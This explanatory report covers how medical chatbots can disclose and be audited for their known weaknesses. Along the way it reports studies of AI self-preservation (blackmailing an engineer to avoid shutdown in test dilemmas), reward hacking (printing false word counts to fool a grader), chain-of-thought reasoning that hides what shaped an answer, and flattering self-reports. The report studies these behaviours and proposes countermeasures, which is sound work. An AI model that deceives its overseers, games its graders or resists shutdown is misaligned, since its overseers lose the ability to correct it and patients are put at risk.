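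Of the 27 open models, 22 predicted about the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three. Most models also overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy. These tests did not use medical images, but they give little reason to trust a chatbot's own account of how well it can read a blurry photograph of a mole.

### Three ways to supply the limitations

Someone therefore has to give the assistant its performance record. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot misses 40% of melanomas on the scalp. A year later, a new version misses only 15% of those but misses more melanomas on the soles of the feet than the old version did.

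The simplest remedy is fixed text in the interface. The company writes a sentence, and ordinary software displays it all the time or whenever the user picks "scalp" from a menu. The model can't soften or omit the warning, and a dermatologist can approve the exact words. But fixed rules work badly in conversation. If the woman types that the spot is "just above my hairline", a rule triggered by the word "scalp" will miss it. When the new version arrives, the old text stays on the screen until someone edits it, so patients see an exaggerated warning about the scalp and no warning about the feet.

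Alternatively, the company can maintain a list of the assistant's limitations. Each entry gives the weakness, the patients it affects, the figure, the version and date, and what the user should do. The software adds the relevant entries to the text that the model reads before it answers. The model can then connect a patient's phrase "just above my hairline" with the entry about scalps. Updating the list takes minutes and needs no retraining. The model may still overlook an entry or apply it to the wrong patient, and a new version may use the list less reliably than the old one. The company would have to check how well the model uses the list with every release.

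Training the model on its limitations stores them in the model itself, so it can give a warning even where no list is available, such as in an app that another company has built on it. The main drawback comes with updates. The model may keep repeating the 40% figure after the improvement, and the warnings may disappear altogether if the company switches to a different underlying model.

Training can also change the behavior that a warning describes. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at predicting that behavior, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

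A company can combine fixed text, a list of known weaknesses, and training. Fixed text suits the few warnings that must always appear, such as an instruction to call 911 for signs of a stroke. The list should hold the figures. Training should teach the assistant to consult the list and explain what it finds, because that habit remains useful when the figures change.

### What models can report about themselves

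Models have some ability to predict whether they will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) reports that every model tested was overconfident, although most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

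Asking a model for more than a confidence score may help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their answers in six ways besides confidence. For tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, a model's rating of the effort involved best predicted whether it would fail. A chatbot could use such a rating to flag a difficult case, but the rating wouldn't reveal that the chatbot does worse on scalps.

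Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can describe their own behavior. One of their nine tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, which is a serious fault in a medical chatbot. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.04 when models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. With the exact questions, they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

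The models' answers therefore described AI assistants in general and contained little about the particular model. They were also flattering, since models admitted to less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked the same question about a generic AI. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. A hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot will learn very little by asking it about its faults.

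Earlier studies of trained models were more encouraging. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when their behavior did. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that language models are aware of behaviors they learned in training. If that held for clinical assistants, a chatbot whose training favored home care might be able to report that it leans that way.

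Kim and Moon's results suggest that this doesn't extend to weaknesses. They trained models to predict their own accuracy on some kinds of visual task, then tested them on new kinds. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but they identified the harder of two new tasks only 48% to 68% of the time. Models trained on another model's record did just as well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) adds that even trained self-reports should count only as advice, and that an unreliable one can be worse than none.

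Kim and Moon found a more useful signal in the probabilities of the models' answers than in the models' statements. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can calculate how probable the model's chosen answer was. The researchers averaged these probabilities over five questions of each kind, without telling the model or the software which answers were right. The averages partly tracked the weaknesses that set one model apart from the others. They scored 0.26 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (a perfect match), compared with 0.12 for the predictions that models made beforehand. The confidence that models stated after answering revealed little about these weaknesses.

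That is still a weak signal, and not every company lets outsiders see the probabilities. But a developer could use it to decide what to test next. If a chatbot's answer probabilities were unusually low for photographs of the scalp, the developer would have good reason to collect photographs of scalp melanomas and measure how many the chatbot misses.

### When the written reasoning leaves out the cue

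Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor might hope that this reasoning would reveal any shortcut the model took. For example, if a chatbot had advised home care because of a patient's spelling, its reasoning might mention the spelling.

An AI model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint toward one answer to a question and checking whether the hint changes the model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions without planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

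As chatbots become more capable, they may give fewer clues about why they made a mistake. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also says OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If an assistant's explanation mentions only symptoms, patients can't conclude that only symptoms affected its advice. Gourabathina and colleagues changed the style of patients' messages and compared the advice. Their experiments are much better evidence of what affects the advice than anything a model writes about its own reasons.

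### How training can reward silence

Developers adjust a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scores encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test's designers choose. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

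$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering pays only if the first amount is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives

$$p(1-t) > (1-p)t, \quad \text{which simplifies to } p > t.$$

The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A chatbot with 70% confidence in a drug dose can expect $0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2$ points for stating it, so answering "I don't know" scores higher. If wrong answers carry no penalty ($t = 0$), stating the dose is worth 0.7 points on average, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher than abstaining.

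Most tests work in the second way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A company that picks its models by those scores will tend to pick models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the confidence threshold $t$ in each test's instructions. They agree that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it does, but think this is impractical for general tests. Developers of a medical chatbot have an easier job, since they could at least set a higher $t$ for drug doses than for explanations of jargon.

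People's ratings may also discourage disclosure. Developers train models on which answers people prefer, and patients in the Duke experiment were slightly less satisfied with messages labeled as written by AI. If raters mark down an answer for containing an unwelcome warning, the model will learn to leave warnings out.

Penalizing the model whenever it omits a warning that applies is the obvious correction, but it will teach the model to put a disclaimer on every answer if needless warnings go unpenalized. Suppose the model loses $m$ points for each omission and none for a needless warning. If a weakness has probability $q$ of applying to the patient, silence loses $qm$ points on average and a warning loses none, so warning is the better choice whenever $q$ is above zero. A model can seldom rule out every weakness, so it will learn to warn every time, which can cause more errors than it prevents.

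The developer therefore has to charge for needless warnings too. If each one costs $n$ points, a warning costs $(1-q)n$ on average, and it pays only when

$$q > \frac{n}{m+n}.$$

If an omission counts as nine times as bad as a needless warning, the model should warn when the chance that the weakness applies exceeds 10%. It would then warn a patient who writes that her spot is on her scalp, but not one who writes that it is on her back. If she writes only that it is "on my head", the assistant should ask where. Answering takes her a few seconds, so the scoring should reward the question when her answer would determine whether to warn her.

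### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues tested a reward that makes overconfidence costly. In their method, described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between its confidence and that result. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

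$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term is largest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right, so it can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average if it states 60%, and about 0.24 if it states 95%.

The researchers trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that often lacked some of the information needed to answer them. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% with ordinary rewards).

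On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training. That is a large improvement, but patients should still be wary of a chatbot with an error of that size. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may do better or worse. A medical developer would need to train and test its model on realistic clinical questions.

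Even perfect calibration would only partly solve the disclosure problem, because confidence scores that are accurate on average can still be too high for lesions on the scalp. A score also gives the patient no reason for the doubt. "I'm 70% sure" is less useful to her than "I miss more melanomas on the scalp, so ask a dermatologist to look at it."

### Separate reports on honesty

A model's answer has to be correct, helpful and pleasant, and admitting a fault may lower its score on some of these. OpenAI tried to remove that conflict by having the model write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits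 it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehavior.

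In a more impressive experiment, the company trained the model to write sentences with set numbers of words, but had a weaker model that was bad at counting judge the results. The model learned to fool the judge by printing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a convincing lie takes more work than an honest admission, which is easy to write and verify.

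This could help with note-writing tools. Suppose a template has a field for a lung examination that the doctor never did, and the tool fills it with "lungs clear". In a confession, the tool could report that nothing in the recording supports the entry, and the clinic could hold the note until the doctor corrected it.

Confessions would help much less with a subgroup performance gap. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or hadn't detected its own mistake. A chatbot that misreads a scalp melanoma as harmless hasn't detected its mistake or broken any instruction it could identify, so its report would be sincere but wrong. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to problems developers ask about but not to those they never thought to ask about.

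A hospital could partly avoid this problem by requiring each confession to state which entries on the list of limitations applied to the patient and whether the answer had mentioned them. The model could do this without detecting its own diagnostic errors, because it would only have to compare the answer with the list.

### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

Developers can also train a model on examples of good conduct, and the content of those examples makes a large difference. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning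 about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Examples in which a user faced the ethical problem and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked equally well, with only about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of imitation dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that developers should teach principles together with demonstrations.

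They also found that models remembered Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, better after training on ordinary documents about it than after training on the same material as questions and answers. They suspect that training on answers about unfamiliar facts may teach a model that assistants make things up. A company that wanted its chatbot to know how the limitation list works could therefore write documents about the list and its purpose, and use example conversations to teach it to give the warnings. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that such documents affect what a model learns from later examples.

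Good values can't replace the list. A model can recognize from the story alone that blackmail is wrong, but it needs the figure to recognize that a warning about scalps is missing.

### Will the training carry over to real patients?

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues had found that training directly on imitation dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A chatbot that reliably gives the scalp figure during training might omit it when a patient writes in Spanish, asks for a one-line answer or mentions the spot while booking an appointment.

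However, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods reduced the faults, including on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in larger models. They also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

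The agents could measure their progress on those ten faults with existing public tests. Telling patients about a listed weakness could become a similarly well-defined task if someone built a good test for it. Being open about limits in general is closer to the character training that Lindsey describes, so developers have less reason to expect it to carry over.

### A proposed training set

The following design is a proposal, not a tested method. It builds on matched cases, which are alike except for the detail that determines whether a weakness applies. For the mole chatbot, one group of cases might look like this:

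| What the user writes | What the limitation list contains | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| A new dark spot on my scalp | Misses 40% of melanomas on the scalp | Warn, and recommend a dermatologist |
| A new dark spot on my back | The same entry | Ordinary advice, with no scalp warning |
| A new dark spot on my arm, and I once had a rash on my scalp | The same entry | Ordinary advice, with no scalp warning |
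| A new dark spot on my head | The same entry | Ask exactly where it is |
| A new dark spot on my scalp | Nobody has tested this version on scalps | Explain that its accuracy there is unknown, and recommend a dermatologist |
| A new dark spot on my scalp | No entry, because new tests found no gap | Ordinary advice, with no scalp warning |

The first four cases teach the model to match a weakness to a patient, and the last two teach it to rely on the current list of weaknesses. Without those last two, the model could memorize that scalps need a warning and keep giving it after the company had fixed the problem.

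Developers could draft the cases with a language model, as Kutasov and colleagues did. The most important step in their process was giving the model the relevant part of the constitution and having it rewrite each response. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%. For the clinical assistant, developers would give the model the limitation entry and a guide to clear wording for the rewrite, and dermatologists would check a sample. Each warning should include its reason in a few words, such as "because your spot is on the scalp".

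The scoring should penalize both omitted and needless warnings, but the mix of training conversations also matters. If half of them contain a warning but only one real patient in fifty needs one, the model may warn far too often. The developers could add many ordinary conversations that need no warning.

The training set could also teach the model to use race as a shortcut for deciding when to warn. If most of the set's warnings concern software that is less accurate for Black patients, and most of its cases without warnings describe white patients, the model might learn to warn Black patients about every tool, including those that work equally well for them. To prevent this, the set needs many Black patients to whom no weakness applies and many white patients to whom one does.

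## How can an assistant's disclosures be checked?

An auditor can test an assistant on conversations for which clinicians have already decided what it should disclose, then count its mistakes. If the assistant gives the warning in 59 out of 59 conversations that need one, that is good evidence that it omits fewer than 5% of such warnings. No published audit appears to have tested a chatbot this way on its own documented weaknesses. Researchers have mostly measured related behavior, such as whether chatbots add general disclaimers or recognize emergencies.

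### An audit step by step

Suppose an auditor is checking the mole chatbot that misses 40% of melanomas on the scalp. The first step is to list its documented weaknesses, using published studies and incident reports as well as the maker's own list of limitations. An audit based only on the maker's list can't reveal what the maker left out.

Clinicians then write a matched pair of cases for each weakness, like the ones in the proposed training set. For example, a new dark spot might be just above the patient's hairline in one case and just above her elbow in the other. Without the second case, a chatbot that warned everyone would get a perfect score. The cases must also be new, since the chatbot may have memorized any that its developers used in training.

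A second clinician should check the cases before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, because small changes in wording can change the right response. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a physician check 60 patient messages that an AI had rewritten, and replaced the eight whose content or apparent urgency had changed.

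The auditor runs each case several times, each time in a new conversation, because the same question can get different answers. The test should use the product that patients use, with the same hidden instructions from the company.

Finally, the auditor counts three kinds of error separately: omitted warnings, needless warnings and false figures. A figure is false if the chatbot makes it up, and also if it was true only of last year's version. Here are invented results for two versions of the chatbot:

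| Error | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a warning that applied | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Gave a warning that didn't apply | 40 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Gave a false figure, when it gave one | 1 of 90 | 9 of 80 |

Version B scores 92.5% and version A 79% when judged only on whether they warn correctly. But version B fails to warn 12 in 100 patients with scalp spots, and more than a tenth of its figures are wrong. If one patient in fifty needs the warning, version A would give about 20 correct warnings and 392 needless ones in 1,000 conversations. Neither version is ready for patients, and a single score would not have shown why.

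### Follow-up questions, other languages and pressure

Many failures will appear only after the first message. A patient who hears that the chatbot is less reliable for scalp conditions may ask how often it's wrong, and the chatbot may invent a number. Other patients mention the important detail late, or only when the chatbot asks.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed the patient's information in up to three stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of answers, even though the researchers had told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. A chatbot with this habit would often advise the patient whose spot is "on my head" without finding out whether the scalp warning applied.

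The auditor therefore needs to write the patient's replies in advance, so that a chatbot that asks a good question gets an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this kind of test the most important experiment missing from research on chatbot triage, including their own. Fixed replies are also safer than having a second AI play the patient, because simulated patients predicted real people's behavior poorly in the study by Bean and colleagues.

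The auditor should repeat the pairs in every language the company offers, using human translators, because a good result in English is weak evidence of a good result in Spanish. The Mount Sinai researchers who tested ChatGPT Health left other languages for later work.

Some of the conversations should include pressure. A frightened patient might write, "Please just tell me it's nothing," or a husband might say that his wife always worries too much. Mount Sinai's test included people who minimized the symptoms. Pressure can also come from the operator, the company that builds an app on someone else's model. It might give the chatbot hidden instructions to keep users calm and never mention errors. An operator can reasonably choose a gentle tone, but the auditor should still record a failure if the chatbot omits the scalp warning.

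### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a chatbot omits the warning in a share $r$ of the cases where it applies. The chance that it gives the warning in all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $r$ is below 5%, the auditor needs enough cases that a chatbot with a 5% omission rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

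That makes 59 cases. For an omission rate below 1%, the same calculation gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, or 299 cases.

These numbers apply only if the chatbot omits no warnings. If it omits one, the auditor needs 93 cases for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit. A good chatbot that omits only 2% of warnings has just a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without an omission, so an auditor who wants to avoid rejecting it should plan a larger test and allow a few omissions.

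A maker could also repeat the audit until its chatbot passed by chance. A chatbot that omits 5% of warnings would pass about one audit in twenty, so it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The maker should therefore have to report every attempt.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent what real patients write. Running one case 59 times shows only how the chatbot handles that case. The finding that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies has this problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it came from 33 errors in 64 responses to four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. The descriptions covered two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors came from the asthma cases. The figure is a poor estimate of how often the product underrates emergencies in general, and it shouldn't appear on a limitation list without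 that qualification.

The test cases would also be unrepresentative if every patient spelled correctly and described the spot in one clear sentence. Passing 299 such cases wouldn't show how the assistant responds to typos and dramatic language, which changed chatbots' advice in experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues.

The totals grow quickly because a result for scalps in English doesn't apply to feet in Spanish. Ten weaknesses, four languages and three levels of pressure make 120 combinations, which would require 7,080 cases at 59 each. The audit would need another 7,080 cases in which no warning applies. Software can run that many in a day, but clinicians can't write them all. An auditor could have a language model draft variations and clinicians check a sample of them, and save the stricter 299-case test for weaknesses that could kill someone.

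### What existing tests measure

The best-known test of medical chatbots is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the test contains 5,000 conversations in several languages and 48,562 scoring criteria, written with 262 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes parts of the test that cover hedging, referring emergencies and asking for missing context. Physicians also labeled some conversations by whether there was uncertainty and, if so, whether it came from missing information or from medicine itself.

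These labels can be used to test whether a chatbot responds cautiously when the question is uncertain, but not whether it can identify its own weak points. The woman's question about her scalp may be clear and easy for a dermatologist to answer, even though this chatbot often gets it wrong.

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of HealthBench, tests the questions that clinicians ask. It reports that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than human physicians who had unlimited time and web access. About a third of the examples come from physicians deliberately trying to make the model fail, and the developers favored examples that were hard for OpenAI's models. A score on such a test can show progress between model versions, but a hospital can't convert it into an error rate for ordinary use.

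General disclaimers are easier to count, and they had almost disappeared from chatbots' answers to medical questions by early 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave models from several companies 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The only 2022 model included disclaimers in 26.3% of its answers to the medical questions, while the 2025 models averaged 0.97%.

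For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is a real decline but a smaller one than they report.

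The study also found that models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. It recommends a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The evidence on warnings supports adapting disclaimers but not putting one on every answer. The woman would also have learned nothing about scalps from "I am not a doctor", so a chatbot could score 100% on this measure and still fail the audit described above.

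### Audits of consumer chatbots in 2026

The ChatGPT Health study tested something closer to a case-level warning, an alert that was supposed to direct users in danger of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when people described how they intended to hurt themselves. Evaluators can detect this kind of failure by counting needless and omitted warnings separately, but would miss it if they counted only how often the alert appeared.

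The study's triage results depended heavily on how the chatbot had to answer. The original researchers made it choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four emergency descriptions to six leading models. With the original wording and answer format, the models underrated the emergencies 17% of the time. When the messages sounded more like a patient, the models underrated the emergencies 21% of the time if they had to answer with one letter and 50% of the time if they answered in ordinary prose.

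The graders put every prose answer that counted as a mistake in the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". But many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if her blood sugar reading was high or she couldn't take one. A physician who read two of them judged them safe. The researchers tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself, and they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the graders scored it. Still, anyone auditing disclosures should let the chatbot answer as it would answer a patient, because whether it gives a warning might depend on the format.

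When an assistant answers in prose, an auditor should record where a warning appears as well as whether it appears. Hua and colleagues, for example, reproduce a reply from ChatGPT-5.5 to someone who felt dizzy. It gives self-care advice, a long list of emergency signs and some possible causes before the questions that should have come first.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underrated. Their stated confidence would not have alerted anyone to these errors, which were the worst in the study.

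### Can AI grade the answers?

An audit of thousands of conversations needs AI graders, and they agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, which isn't very well. In HealthBench, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases overall, and on 30.0% of those about asking for context. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference.

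Better criteria can bring automated grading considerably closer to expert judgment. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared automated grading with the judgments of six experts, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.431 with a grading method already used in industry and 0.787 with the paper's new criteria.

Graders are also better at identifying what an answer says than at judging whether it is good. In the triage experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two AI graders disagreed about 11.5% of the prose answers to patient-style messages. A physician reviewed 15 disputed answers and agreed with at least one grader every time about what the chatbot had recommended. But the physician's view of the right advice matched the test's official answer in only 6 of the 15.

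Disclosure audits look for specific statements. It is much easier to tell whether an answer includes a warning that the chatbot is less accurate on the scalp than whether the answer is suitably cautious, and ordinary software can compare a stated figure with the one on the list.

Grading errors still weaken the result. If a grader detects only 70% of omitted warnings, 59 apparent passes support an omission rate below about 7% rather than 5%. Clinicians should therefore read every answer the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes. A second grader from a different company could help find doubtful cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a smaller model under physicians' supervision.

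### Who could run the audit

The maker can test a new version before any patient uses it, but it also gains from a good result. Other auditors have less to gain from a good result, but they usually have less access.

| Auditor | Main strength | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can test before release and fix what it finds | Clinicians, and someone outside the company to check the scoring |
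| Hospital | Knows its own patients and languages | The limitation list, conversation logs, notice of updates and a contract that permits testing |
| Regulator | Can compare products and act on failures | Legal power to obtain unpublished results, including failed audits |
| Independent laboratory | Has no stake in the product | The exact version patients use, the limitation list and permission to publish |

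Access to the real product is hard to get. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region, and Sharma and colleagues reached every model through the interface for software developers. Neither approach shows what a company's own instructions add to or remove from an answer.

An independent laboratory should keep some cases secret so that developers can't train on them. Hua and colleagues released about half of their final test cases openly and hold the rest under a data agreement. If a chatbot does much better on the public half, its developers may have trained it on those cases.

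It would make sense for the maker to run the full audit on every version, for an independent laboratory to repeat part of it with secret cases, and for each hospital to add a small test in its own patients' languages, covering their common complaints. The AMA's guide advises hospitals to decide in advance whether they or the vendor will monitor a tool, and how the vendor will announce updates and get them approved.

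### Adding new weaknesses to the list

An audit can test only the weaknesses on its list, so someone has to keep looking for others. Suppose a dermatologist reports that the mole chatbot mistook a melanoma under a patient's toenail for a bruise. One report doesn't establish a weakness, since any chatbot makes some random errors. The maker should search its logs for similar conversations, then test the chatbot on photographs of nails with known diagnoses. Until the results are in, the maker can list the chatbot's accuracy on nails as unknown.

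If the test confirms the problem, the maker adds the figure to the disclosure, with the date and version, and clinicians write new pairs of cases. The maker then reruns the old cases too, because a chatbot that has just learned to warn about nails may start giving the same warning when someone asks about a fingertip.

Incident reports can reveal new kinds of error, but they are a poor measure of how common those errors are. A patient whose melanoma the chatbot missed may not learn of the cancer for a year, and may never connect the missed diagnosis with the chatbot. Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of real conversations, an idea that appears in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, according to Lenz. They would need patients' permission or a secure way to remove identifying details. For rare weaknesses, a simple random sample would be inefficient. If one conversation in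 fifty concerns a scalp, reviewers would have to read about 2,950 conversations to find 59, so they should search for scalp conversations and sample from those.

### The Pieces settlement

A company that advertises an error rate without good evidence may break consumer protection law. In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records and drafts notes for hospital staff. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2024) describes the settlement as the first of its kind.

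Pieces had advertised that its software produced "critical" hallucinations less than 0.001% of the time and "severe" ones less than once in 100,000, which is the same rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. According to Healthcare Dive, the state alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and could have deceived those hospitals.

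Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says that Pieces agreed either to explain clearly in its marketing what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. According to State AG Report, the company must also disclose any known risk of error and how it calculates its metrics. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* adds that Pieces must make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the software.

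Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the state can end it after one. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but the company said this was not a financial settlement.

To support the advertised rate of less than 1 severe error per 100,000 outputs with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe errors. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough to sample from, but checking 300,000 by hand would have been an enormous job.

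The required definitions matter just as much, because one severe error per 100,000 sentences would be a much worse record than one per 100,000 summaries, each of which has many sentences. Asgari and colleagues found major inventions in about 0.65% of the sentences in their generated notes, or 650 per 100,000. Their result shows why a hospital should ask what the company counted before accepting such a number, though it doesn't show that Pieces was wrong, since the software and the definition of a serious error were different. The reported terms protect hospitals and their staff, but none of them requires anyone to tell patients about the errors.

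### Enforcement since then

In October 2026, at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, among other harms. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office alleges that the company deceived residents about the chatbot's safety. These allegations are broader than the one against Pieces, which was about specific numbers that an auditor could check.

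The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It has subpoenaed both companies over possible violations and wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry became public amid concern about AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

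The FTC's subpoenas cover marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), so the agency could come across claims about medical accuracy. Nothing reported so far suggests that it is examining how often these chatbots give wrong medical advice or what they tell patients about their weaknesses. A company that advertises good audit results would be making a claim about medical accuracy. To defend that claim, it would need to show how many independent cases it ran, what it counted as an omission and which version it tested.
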